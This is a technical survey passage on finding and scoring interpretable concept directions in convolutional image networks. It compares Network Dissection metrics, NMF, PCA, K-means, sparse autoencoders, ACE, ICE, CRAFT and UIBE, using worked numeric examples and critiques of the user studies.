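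S2 is also sensitive to how one assigns the labels. In the example with three detectors, suppose the weaker sky detector has an IoU of 0.19 for "cloud". Calling it "cloud" instead of "sky" lowers S1 from 0.60 to 0.59 but raises S2 from 0.40 to 0.59, even though the directions are the same. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge in the UIBE paper that another labelling procedure might change their scores.

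The mean IoU avoids the dependence on size, but it can rise when the basis gets worse. It is 0.20 for the three detectors, and deleting the car detector raises it to 0.25, although the remaining basis can no longer find cars. S1 and S2 both fall, as they should.

### Coverage and redundancy

For EDDP, Doumanoglou and colleagues added two statistics that describe how the detectors divide up the images. Coverage is the share of grid positions at which at least one detector fires. Redundancy is the average number of detectors that fire at a position. If 2, 1, 1 and 0 detectors fire at four positions, coverage is 0.75 and redundancy is 1.0.

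Coverage and redundancy can be computed without labels, but they don't measure whether the detectors are meaningful. For example, a single detector that fires everywhere has perfect coverage and a redundancy of 1. High coverage is useful for explanations because there is no detected concept to report at a position where nothing fires. The best redundancy is less obvious. A patch of a red car door may belong to "red", "car" and "door", so a redundancy of 1 can mean that the basis leaves out concepts that apply.

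Thresholds affect both statistics directly. With the 0.5% rule, the average redundancy on the grid positions used to set the thresholds is 0.005 × I, whatever the channels detect, which gives 2.56 for 512 channels and 10.24 for 2,048. Doumanoglou and colleagues report similar values for natural bases: 1.79 and 2.12 for two networks with 512 channels, and 10.29 and 11.18 for two with 2,048. The higher redundancy of the wider layers may therefore have little to do with what their channels detect.

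### Precision, recall and monosemanticity

Precision and recall separate two kinds of error that IoU combines. If TP is the number of positions where a detector correctly fires, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positions it misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

A low IoU alone does not distinguish a detector that misses most of a concept from one that fires mostly on other things. Suppose sky covers 100 positions. A detector that fires at 25 positions, 20 of which show sky, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.2 and an IoU of 20/105, or 0.19. A detector that fires at 400 positions, 80 of which show sky, has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.8 and an IoU of 80/420, which is also 0.19. A person looking at the masks would see mostly sky in the first case and mostly other things in the second.

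Doumanoglou and colleagues measure each detector's precision, recall, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and average precision, then average each metric over all detectors. They treat high precision as a sign of monosemanticity, which means that a detector responds to a single concept. But precision, like IoU, can be low for a consistent detector if Broden has no label for what it detects.

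They therefore also measure monosemanticity without labels, using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For each detector they select 100 images in which it is most confident, cut out a rectangle around the detected region, and use CLIP to turn each cut-out into a vector. The detector's score is the average distance between these vectors over all pairs, of which there are 4,950. Averaging over the detectors gives

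M = mean over i of [mean over pairs a ≠ b of ‖e_a − e_b‖],

where e_a and e_b are the CLIP vectors of two cut-outs for detector i. A lower M means that the cut-outs for each detector resemble one another more.

The two measures do not always agree. In VGG16, the natural basis had a mean precision of 0.58 and an EDDP basis had 0.61, a small difference given how much detectors vary within each basis. Their CLIP distances were 7.50 and 6.95, a clear gap given that all the bases in that network had values between 6.88 and 7.87. The EDDP detectors may be consistent in ways that Broden's labels do not describe, or the CLIP distances may reflect something other than the concept, such as a shared background in the rectangles.

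M is also biased toward narrow detectors. A detector for a single breed of dog will tend to have a lower distance than one for all dogs, though each responds to a single concept. And since M uses only the most confident detections, a detector that responds strongly to sky and moderately to snow can still score well. Doumanoglou and colleagues present Broden's labels and CLIP as substitutes for human judgement, and did not test their detectors with human raters.

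### Missing concepts and poorly fitting labels

Network Dissection always finds a best label, even if the right one is not in its list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, give an example from a scene network. One unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were not labelled in the dataset, ADE20K. The best match was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093. A reader would not have noticed the problem from the score or the name, because the IoU is more than twice the usual cut-off and shops do have brand names on them. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new label had a higher IoU.

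In other cases the list contains a related concept at the wrong level of description. Zhou and colleagues show a channel that people described as detecting windows, but the procedure gave it the texture label "chequered". For another channel, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". In both cases, the two names probably fit the images that activate the channel most, but they lead to different expectations about new images. For example, a chequered tablecloth should activate a texture detector but not a window detector.

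The problem is worse when the labelled images come from a different domain than the network's training images. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K's photographs of rooms and streets to examine a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish bird species. The best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, which are very high scores for this field. They show that the units respond to images of pool tables and cars, but provide little information about what the units do on images of birds. In a user study of 100 people, those who rated these explanations gave them an average of 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for explanations with bird-related concepts.

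### Compositional labels

Some directions respond to several things, or to one thing only in certain circumstances. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection so that a label can be a logical formula, such as "blue AND (NOT water)". The procedure combines the concept masks pixel by pixel with AND, OR and AND NOT, and searches for the formula with the highest IoU.

Trying every formula is impractical, since 1,197 concepts give more than a billion ordered triples. La Rosa and Gilpin follow the original work in allowing at most three concepts per formula and using beam search. The search keeps the five best formulas at each length and extends only those.

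A single concept is also a formula, so allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best available IoU on the images used for labelling. A higher score therefore does not prove that an explanation is better, and S1 from compositional labels is not comparable with S1 from single-concept labels. The label "cat OR dog" may mean that a unit has two separate roles, or that it responds to furry animals and the vocabulary lacks that concept.

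La Rosa and Gilpin's results show that an explanation can score high without being meaningful. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately. In a ResNet-18 for scenes, the mean IoU was 0.219 for the lowest range and 0.070 for the highest. But in the lowest range, the search often returned the same uninformative formula for different units, because the activations matched no particular concept. The overlap was probably large because weak activations cover much of an image, as do common things like buildings.

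### Names without a fixed list

A person can also name a direction by looking at the image patches with the largest projections onto it, as Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest for uses of UIBE where no labels exist. The person can choose any name, but has to spend time on each direction. Recent work replaces either the human outlines or the human observer with another model.

La Rosa and Gilpin replace the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, CAT-Seg, which takes a user's list of concepts and marks each one in the images from its text description. To see how much this changes the names, they compared the results with those from human outlines on ADE20K, for the same 512 units. In the five activation ranges, from lowest to highest, the explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. Agreement was lowest for the strongest activations, which are the ones Network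 Dissection uses. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". In others the segmentation model was wrong, as when it marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

Participants in the user study rated both sets of names 3.53 out of 5 for alignment with the scene network's activations. The new procedure had slightly higher IoUs in the highest range (0.079 against 0.070), but this comparison has limited value because each procedure measured overlap with its own masks.

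Other methods replace the observer, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several. Describe-and-Dissect uses pretrained language models to write a description from the images that activate a unit most. MAIA gives a language model tools, so it can also generate or edit images and see how the unit responds. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. *LINE* (2026) names units in repeated rounds, using a language model and an image generator without additional training. It becomes expensive for large numbers of units and is less suitable for fields such as medical or satellite imaging, where good generators may not exist.

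Generating or editing images makes it possible to test a unit's label on images that a fixed dataset may not contain. For example, if the label is "crosswalk", one can create an image of horizontal lines without a street and see whether the unit still responds.

A direction can also receive a fluent description even if it represents no concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that methods based on the most activating images do not account for the possibility that a unit has no well-defined function. Even a random direction has some images with the highest projection, and a language model can usually find something that they share. Network Dissection at least leaves a direction unnamed if its score is below a cut-off.

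Free descriptions also make it harder to score a whole basis, because S2 depends on which labels count as the same. A fixed list settles that in advance, but with free text, "car", "automobile" and "parked vehicle" are three concepts unless someone merges them.

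## Finding directions by reconstructing activations

Without labels, a method needs another criterion for choosing directions. A common one is reconstruction, where summing one part per direction should rebuild each feature vector. *Concept Embedding Analysis* sorts reconstruction methods into clustering and matrix factorisation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat them all as one factorisation problem with different constraints.

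### One factorisation, several constraints

Let A be a matrix with n rows and D columns, in which each row is a feature vector. The method looks for I directions, which form the columns of a matrix W, and for a matrix U of codes with n rows and I columns, so that

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

For a single feature vector x with codes u_1, …, u_I, this means

x ≈ u_1w_1 + u_2w_2 + … + u_Iw_I.

The code u_i is the amount of direction w_i in the vector. The method chooses U and W to minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and U Wᵀ.

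Different sets of directions can give the same reconstruction, because one can mix the directions with one another and undo the mixing in the codes. The directions a method finds therefore depend on its constraints as well as on the reconstruction error.

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are at right angles and have length 1 |
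| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and W contain no negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, and each row of U has at most K non-zero codes |

### Three patches as an example

Suppose a layer has two channels, and three patches have the feature vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). The first patch shows sky, the second leaves, and the third both. The table gives the codes that three of the methods find with two directions.

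| Patch | Feature vector | NMF: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Uncentred PCA: (1, 1) and (1, −1) | K-means: (3, 1.5) and (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | (3, 0) | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Leaves | (0, 3) | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and −1.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

NMF returns the two axes, up to scale. Because the second value of (3, 0) is zero and its parts are non-negative, every part must also have zero as its second value. One direction must therefore lie along the first axis, and by the same argument the other lies along the second. Each direction represents one concept, and the codes correctly describe the third patch as sky plus leaves.

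PCA returns the eigenvectors of AᵀA, the directions along which the data have the largest sum of squares. Here

AᵀA = [18, 9; 9, 18],

with eigenvector (1, 1) for the eigenvalue 27 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 9. (The table leaves out the scaling to length 1.) The first direction stands for "sky and leaves together" and the second for "more sky than leaves". Both reconstruct the patches perfectly, but neither represents one of the two concepts. The patch of sky has to be written as half a mixture plus half a contrast, and the patch of leaves needs a negative code.

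Singular value decomposition (SVD), also proposed for finding concepts, gives the same directions when applied directly to A. Standard PCA first subtracts the average vector, here (2, 2). In this example, the directions stay the same but their order reverses, with sums of squares of 9 for (1, −1) and 3 for (1, 1). Centring can also hide a concept. If a third channel had the value 5 in every patch, subtracting the average would remove it. Fel, Boutin and their co-authors give the example of dog heads, which PCA may rank as unimportant for the class "dog" because nearly every image has one.

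K-means has to assign the mixed patch to one of the two clusters. In the table, it joins the sky cluster, whose centre moves to (3, 1.5), halfway between the two patches. Assigning it to the leaves cluster would be equally good. With three clusters, K-means would reconstruct all the patches, but "sky and leaves" would be a third concept unrelated to the other two.

NMF requires non-negative activations because sums of non-negative parts can't produce a negative number. Most CNNs meet this condition after a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. NMF can't accurately reconstruct a layer's output before the ReLU, or the output of a network whose activation function lets negative values through.

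Whether NMF recovers the pure concepts also depends on the data. Suppose the three vectors are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), so that every patch contains some of both concepts. The axes still reconstruct them exactly, but so do the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), with codes of 0.75 and 0.75 for the third patch, and many pairs of directions between these and the axes. NMF finds the pure concepts reliably only if some patches contain each concept alone, or nearly so.

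### Clustering image segments with ACE

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, which replaces TCAV's hand-picked concept images with clusters of image segments. They tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with the Inception-V3 classifier. For each class, ACE works in four steps.

1. It cuts 50 training images into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture objects, parts and textures.
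2. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the remaining area with grey, and records the output of a late layer.
3. It groups the outputs into 25 clusters with K-means.
4. It keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and discards clusters that are too rare.

The last step keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if it has more than 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the images, or if it has more than 100 segments. This removes, for example, a cluster of many grass segments from a single photograph. The remaining segments serve as example images for TCAV, which scores each concept's importance for the class.

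Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000 of them (25 clusters of 40). It therefore explains a class through its most typical segments, and the result doesn't show how much of the layer's output is left out.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people find the clusters coherent. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test mainly shows ACE's clusters aren't obviously incoherent. In a second test, participants chose four segments of one concept over four random segments from the same class 95.6% of the time. When they described the chosen segments in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym, so they evidently agreed less on what the segments show than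 on whether they belong together.

Some of the concepts helped explain the network's classifications. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on blank images. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, so for those classes the segments were usually sufficient without their normal arrangement.

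ACE sometimes returns apparent duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or the clusters should be merged. The method also depends on how the network responds to a segment on a grey background, which is unlike anything in its training data. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that the grey filling can bias the concepts and that each segment can belong to only one cluster.

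### Factorising feature maps with ICE

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses the feature vectors themselves instead of the segments. Its method, ICE, takes the last feature map for all images of a class and makes the vector at each grid position a row of A. In ResNet-50, 1,000 images give 49,000 rows of 2,048 numbers. NMF then finds the directions, and each direction's codes form a grid that can be enlarged and laid over the image as a heatmap.

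"Invertible" refers to mapping the codes back to activations. One can multiply the codes by the directions, pass the reconstructed feature map through the rest of the network, and compare the resulting class scores with the original ones. This comparison, which isn't possible with ACE, measures how much information relevant to the classification is lost in the reconstruction.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test for K-means, PCA and NMF on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 directions per class. PCA preserved the predictions best and K-means did worst. NMF was close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of directions grew, although Zhang and colleagues claim superior fidelity for NMF in their abstract. With 30 or more directions, classifying from the reconstructed activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for NMF and PCA. The test was somewhat lenient because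 it considered only the top five classes as candidates.

PCA's advantage is expected because, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other set of I directions has a lower squared error than the first I found by SVD. PCA starts with the direction that explains the most and adds the next best, while NMF has to fit a new set of directions each time I increases. In return, NMF should give directions that people can understand.

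To test this, Zhang and colleagues showed participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it matched. They also asked participants to describe each concept in one or two words, and measured how consistent the descriptions were. They report that directions from NMF were the most interpretable. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) summarises the result as ICE outperforming ACE. But the baseline was K-means on feature maps, which Zhang and colleagues assumed would behave like ACE, so the study didn't test ACE's segments.

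### Factorising image crops with CRAFT

CRAFT also uses NMF, but applies it to image crops. Fel, Picard and their co-authors first gather the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not. They want to explain the network's decisions rather than the human labels, and an image that the network misclassifies as a shovel may be especially revealing. They cut random crops from these images, enlarge each crop to the input size, and average each channel of the layer's output over the grid. Each crop becomes one row of A, and NMF finds 25 directions.

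The vector for a crop depends only on what is inside the crop, whereas grid positions have large receptive fields, so a boat elsewhere in the image can affect the vector for a patch of sky. Enlarging a crop is also less artificial than surrounding a segment with grey, because many networks are trained on crops of various sizes. However, each crop requires an extra pass through the network, and enlarging it makes details appear at a larger scale than in the original image.

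In ICE, Zhang and colleagues put the vectors from all positions into the same matrix without recording where they came from, so one direction for grass can apply anywhere in an image. Fel, Picard and their co-authors give another reason for preferring crops, which is that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts, but this doesn't follow from the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe. The objection would fit concept vectors trained on a flattened layer, which have separate weights for each position.

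Solving NMF exactly is impractical for problems of this size, so CRAFT's algorithm alternates between two easier problems, finding the best U for a fixed W and then the best W for the new U. Each step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, but the result may be only a local optimum, and another starting point may lead to other directions. Fel, Picard and their co-authors acknowledge this and say that results varied little between runs in an experiment that tracked how class scores change as concepts are removed or added. That is reassuring about the explanations as a whole, but different sets of directions could produce similar changes in the scores.

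### Codes for a new image

Once W is known, explaining a new image doesn't require another factorisation. CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and looks for the non-negative codes that best reconstruct the image's activation vector g:

minimise ‖g − (u_1w_1 + … + u_Iw_I)‖² subject to u_i ≥ 0.

This is a non-negative least squares problem, which has no misleading local optima.

The codes generally differ from the projections w·x that detectors use. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the vector is (3, 3). The second direction alone reconstructs the vector, so the codes are 0 and 3, even though the projection onto (1, 0) is 3. When directions overlap, they can account for the same part of an activation, so each direction's code depends on which others are in the set. Requiring non-negative codes can also leave a reconstruction error. Reconstructing (0, 2) exactly would need a code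 of −2 for the first direction. The best permitted codes are 0 and 1, which give (1, 1).

In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Using the directions for shovels, CRAFT traced the decision mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. People in the shovel photographs often wear ski pants to clear snow, and the legs of the space suit apparently resembled them. An ordinary heatmap could only show that the legs mattered.

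Because CRAFT averages over the grid, the codes don't show where a concept is. To locate it, Fel, Picard and their co-authors calculate how each code would change if individual pixels changed. They do this by differentiating the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy, because the codes come from an optimisation rather than a formula. They can then apply standard heatmap methods to each concept separately. CRAFT ranks the concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the class score each one accounts for.

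They also ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts it found for "chain saw" were mostly groups of crops with similar colours, whereas in a trained network it found the engine, saw blade and tree trunk. The usual concepts therefore depend on training. But the factorisation still grouped crops that had something in common, so visual similarity among the top crops is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept.

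### Splitting a concept in an earlier layer

Some directions remain hard to interpret because they combine several concepts. Fel, Picard and their co-authors attribute this to the last layers, which reduce the differences between images of the same class so that a flat boundary can separate them from other classes.

CRAFT splits an unclear concept into sub-concepts by going back one or more layers. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for that concept, computes their activations in an earlier layer, and applies NMF to those alone. The new directions are sub-concepts, which can be split again in the same way. For the class "parachute", this produced a hierarchy of concepts. The new directions belong to a different feature space, so they can't be added to the original basis.

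The researchers tested the sub-concepts on 73 volunteers, 36 who worked in machine learning and 37 with no expertise in it. Each person had to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept of the same class. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| | Machine learning experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
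| Sub-concept preferred over its parent | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 75.0% (p < 0.001) |

The gain in finding intruders was small, and for experts it could easily be due to chance. In the last row, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, and chose the group of images that it fitted better. They clearly preferred the sub-concept, but a sub-concept is a narrower selection, so its images will usually resemble the crop more closely even if the split has no particular meaning.

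These accuracies are well below the 99% for ACE, but the tasks were different. ACE's participants saw six images instead of five, and the intruders in the two studies came from different sets of concepts.

### Whether CRAFT helps people predict a network

In their main study, Fel, Picard and their co-authors asked whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used a test that Colin, Fel and colleagues had designed earlier. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is these participants' average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a control group that saw the same images and predictions but no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations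 helped.

One task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, another used leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a third used difficult cases of kit foxes and red foxes. Each concept method had 22 to 32 participants per task.

| Explanations | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
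| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's full explanations predicted 94% of the network's answers on average, compared with 62% for those without explanations. CRAFT did better than ACE even without the locations, so its advantage over ACE came at least partly from the concepts themselves.

The result for leaves is much weaker. CRAFT beat the best heatmap methods by 0.02, a negligible difference with about 30 people per group. For foxes, the concept explanations seem to have made participants less accurate. Participants were right 60% of the time without explanations, 52% with CRAFT's and 47% with ACE's. Guessing would give 50%. No method helped on this task. Concepts may be most useful when a network relies on one simple, visible cue that people wouldn't otherwise suspect, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

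### Clustering, PCA and NMF on the same networks

Fel, Boutin and their co-authors compared K-means, PCA and NMF on the last layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They averaged the results over 10 ImageNet classes, using 16,000 images per class. These images were presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

| Measure | Network | PCA | NMF | K-means |
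|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Relative reconstruction error | ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Relative reconstruction error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Share of codes that are zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0% | 68% | 95% |
| Share of codes that are zero | ResNet-50 | 0% | 44% | 95% |
| Share of codes that are zero | MobileNetV2 | 0% | 64% | 95% |
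| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Instability | ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

K-means uses one direction per image, so if 95% of the coefficients are zero, there are about 20 directions. With about 20 directions, even PCA has a relative error of more than half. A concept basis of this size describes a class's main features but misses much of the layer's output.

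NMF's error is only slightly higher than PCA's, and it uses far fewer directions per image. Out of 20 NMF codes, about 11 are non-zero for a ResNet-50 image and about 6 for an EfficientNetV2 image. PCA uses all 20 directions for every image, some with negative codes, which are hard to read as amounts of a concept. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, which the network never produces after a ReLU. In EfficientNetV2, PCA's reconstructions were further from real activations than the other two methods' were, with a score of 2.44 against 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for K-means.

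To measure instability, the researchers extracted directions from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired each direction with its best match, and compared them by cosine similarity. Lower instability means that the subsets produced more similar directions. PCA did badly, probably for two reasons. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate their eigenvectors a long way. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are the same solution but have a cosine similarity of −1. If the researchers didn't correct for that, the score overstates PCA's instability.

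The measure probably makes K-means look better than it is. Its directions are averages of non-negative vectors from one class, so they tend to resemble one another, and pairing a direction with the wrong counterpart worsens the score only slightly. In the example with three patches, the two possible centres (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 3) have a similarity of 0.8, while the two NMF directions have a similarity of zero.

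Fel, Boutin and their co-authors conclude that NMF is the best compromise, which seems fair for explaining one class at a time. They repeated the comparison at several depths of ResNet-50 and got the best results at the last layer. They measure reconstruction and stability but not whether a direction matches a concept. For that, they rely on example images and on the human studies of ICE and CRAFT.

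### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to compute the codes instead of solving for them separately for each vector. It has two parts. The encoder multiplies a feature vector x by a matrix E, adds a vector b, and sets negative results to zero:

u = ReLU(Ex + b).

The decoder then reconstructs the vector as the sum u_1w_1 + … + u_Iw_I, where the w_i are the learned directions. A common version minimises the loss

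‖x − Σ u_iw_i‖² + λ Σ u_i.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large codes and pushes many of them to zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Another version, TopK, drops the second term and instead keeps only the K largest codes for each vector.

An autoencoder can have many more directions than the layer has channels because it reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of them. Without this limit, such a set would be useless for finding concepts, because the natural basis plus any additional directions would already reconstruct every vector perfectly.

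The extra directions can change which concepts the autoencoder finds. With three directions for the patches (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), it can place one along (1, 1) for the third patch. If directions have length 1, that patch then needs one code of 4.24 instead of two codes of 3, which lowers the penalty from 6λ to 4.24λ while keeping the reconstruction exact. The penalty therefore favors representing a frequent combination, such as leaves against the sky, as its own concept, while NMF with two directions would describe it as a sum of two parts.

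Some directions may never be used. If the code u_i is zero for every training vector, small changes to its encoder weights or its direction do not affect the loss. Training then cannot revive the unit, which is called "dead". An autoencoder with 10,000 directions may therefore have far fewer working ones. Remedies include restarting dead units with new weights and adding a loss term that trains them to reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

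The comparison by Fel, Boutin and their co-authors provides limited evidence from convolutional networks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-50 and showed crops for its three most important "rabbit" concepts next to those from K-means, PCA and NMF. The encoder had three layers and only 10 outputs, so the autoencoder had far fewer directions than the ResNet layer has channels. They left the autoencoder out of the numerical comparison.

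### Stability of sparse autoencoders

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe instability as a known problem of sparse autoencoders. Small changes in the sparsity, the number of directions, the starting weights or the training schedule can produce very different directions with similar reconstruction errors. They also cite evidence that even random directions can score similarly on automatic measures of interpretability.

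This is a serious problem for identifying which concepts a network uses. If two runs reconstruct the activations equally well with different directions, the reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two sets. A direction that appears in only one set may result from that run's starting weights. Averaging steadies concept vectors trained with random negatives, but it can't be applied directly here because the directions from separate runs have no labels to match them by.

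*Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of large vision models, addresses the problem with an additional constraint. As Rocchi and colleagues summarise it, each direction must lie in the convex hull of the activations, which means that it is a weighted average of real feature vectors:

w_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, with α_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j α_ij = 1.

K-means centres also satisfy this condition, with equal weights for all members of a cluster. Because the constraint ties the directions to the data, they depend less on the starting weights.

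For the patches (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), NMF could choose the axes or many pairs of directions between them. If each direction must be a weighted average of the patches, neither can lie on an axis, and only (3, 1) and (1, 3) can reconstruct all three patches with non-negative codes. The solution is then unique, up to scale. But if the true concepts are the axes, with sky in the first channel and leaves in the second, the constraint excludes them because no patch shows either one alone. A trustworthy basis must be stable, but a stable method can still consistently return mixtures of concepts.

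Rocchi and colleagues propose using supervised concepts as a partial check on the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. They test whether a few of these directions can be combined, with non-negative weights, into directions learned from human labels. If they can, that is some evidence in favour of the autoencoder's directions. Not all of them need to match a label, since an unsupervised method is supposed to find things that nobody has labelled.

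### One class or all classes

ACE, ICE and CRAFT extract a separate set of directions for each class. They need no concept labels, but they do need a way to identify images of the class, either the dataset's labels or the network's predictions. The alternative is to extract one set from images of all kinds, as UIBE does with Broden and researchers usually do with sparse autoencoders.

Feature vectors from one class lie close together in the last layer, so the directions of its concepts may have small angles between them. Fel, Boutin and their co-authors therefore consider PCA, which requires directions at right angles to each other, a poor fit for a single class but possibly useful for all classes at once.

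Extracting directions separately for each class keeps each explanation short but produces many directions in total. With 25 directions per class, CRAFT would produce 25,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about 12 times the number of channels in ResNet-50's last layer. Many would be near-duplicates, since grass occurs in photographs of cows, golf balls and dogs. The procedure doesn't identify which directions from different classes represent the same concept, so it is hard to find out which classes rely on grass. A single set for all classes makes this comparison direct, because every image has a code for the same grass direction.

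A single set has a different weakness, which is that reconstruction favours common features. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patches show grass with a value of 3 in the first channel, and half of these also have a value of 1 in the second channel because the grass is in shade. The other 10 patches show a dog's collar, with a value of 3 in the third channel. With only two directions available, using one for grass and one for the collar gives a total squared error of about 241, because the difference between sunlit and shaded grass is lost. Using both for grass gives an error of only 90, so the collar gets no direction.

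Extracting directions only from images of dogs can reverse this. If the collar appears in 100 of 1,000 patches and grass in the other 900, leaving out the collar adds 900 to the reconstruction error, while leaving out the shade adds only about 219.

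## Finding directions by searching for sparse concept detectors

When there are as many directions as channels, every rotation of the natural basis reconstructs every feature vector exactly, so reconstruction can't determine which rotation to use. For UIBE, Doumanoglou and colleagues instead search for the rotation in which few detectors fire at each position.

### At most one detector per group

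The idea comes from how a good basis with known concepts behaves. Suppose it has detectors for car, plane, sky, red and white. A patch from the middle of a red car should activate only the car and red detectors. Car, plane and sky exclude one another, as do red and white, so at most one detector in each group should be active at a position. In a basis with hundreds of concepts, nearly all detectors should be inactive at any position.

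UIBE assumes that a basis with sparse detector outputs is likely to be interpretable. The observation that interpretable bases have sparse outputs doesn't establish this, because detectors could fire rarely without matching anything a person would name. The evidence for the method therefore depends on how its directions score against labelled images.

Rotating the basis can reduce the number of detectors that fire for a patch. Suppose a toy layer has three channels, patches of a car have the feature vector (3, 3, 0), patches of sky have (0, 0, 3), and a detector fires when its projection exceeds 2. In the natural basis, two detectors fire for each car patch. Rotating the first two channels by 45 degrees gives the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). A car patch now has the projections 4.24, 0 and 0, so only one detector fires. However, the second detector no longer fires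 for either kind of patch.

### From feature vector to detector output

UIBE computes the output of each detector in four steps.

1. It projects the feature vector x onto the direction w_i. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles, for reasons that concern how concepts relate to one another.
2. It standardises the projections by subtracting their mean μ_i and dividing by their standard deviation s_i.
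3. It subtracts a threshold b and divides by a width M.
4. It applies the sigmoid σ.

The output is therefore

y_i = σ((z_i − b) / M), where z_i = (w_i·x − μ_i) / s_i.

The smaller M is, the closer the sigmoid is to a hard threshold. Standardising puts all the projections on the same scale, so the detectors can share one b and one M. In the original units, detector i then has threshold μ_i + s_i b and width s_i M. The detectors can still fire at different rates, because their projections have differently shaped distributions.

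The method keeps the network fixed and learns only the directions, b, and M. In all their UIBE experiments, Doumanoglou and colleagues set the number of directions I equal to D and searched for better directions starting from the natural basis, where each direction is a single channel.

### The four losses

The sparsity loss measures how widely the response at a position is spread over the detectors. It first turns the outputs into shares, q_i = y_i / Σ_j y_j, and then takes their entropy, averaged over all positions:

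L_s = mean over positions of [−Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i].

The entropy is zero if only one detector responds, and log₂ k if k detectors respond equally. The red car patch therefore has an entropy of 1 bit when the detectors for car and red respond equally, even though both are correct. UIBE's observation allows one detector per group, but the loss has no information about the groups, so it would favour a single detector for "red car".

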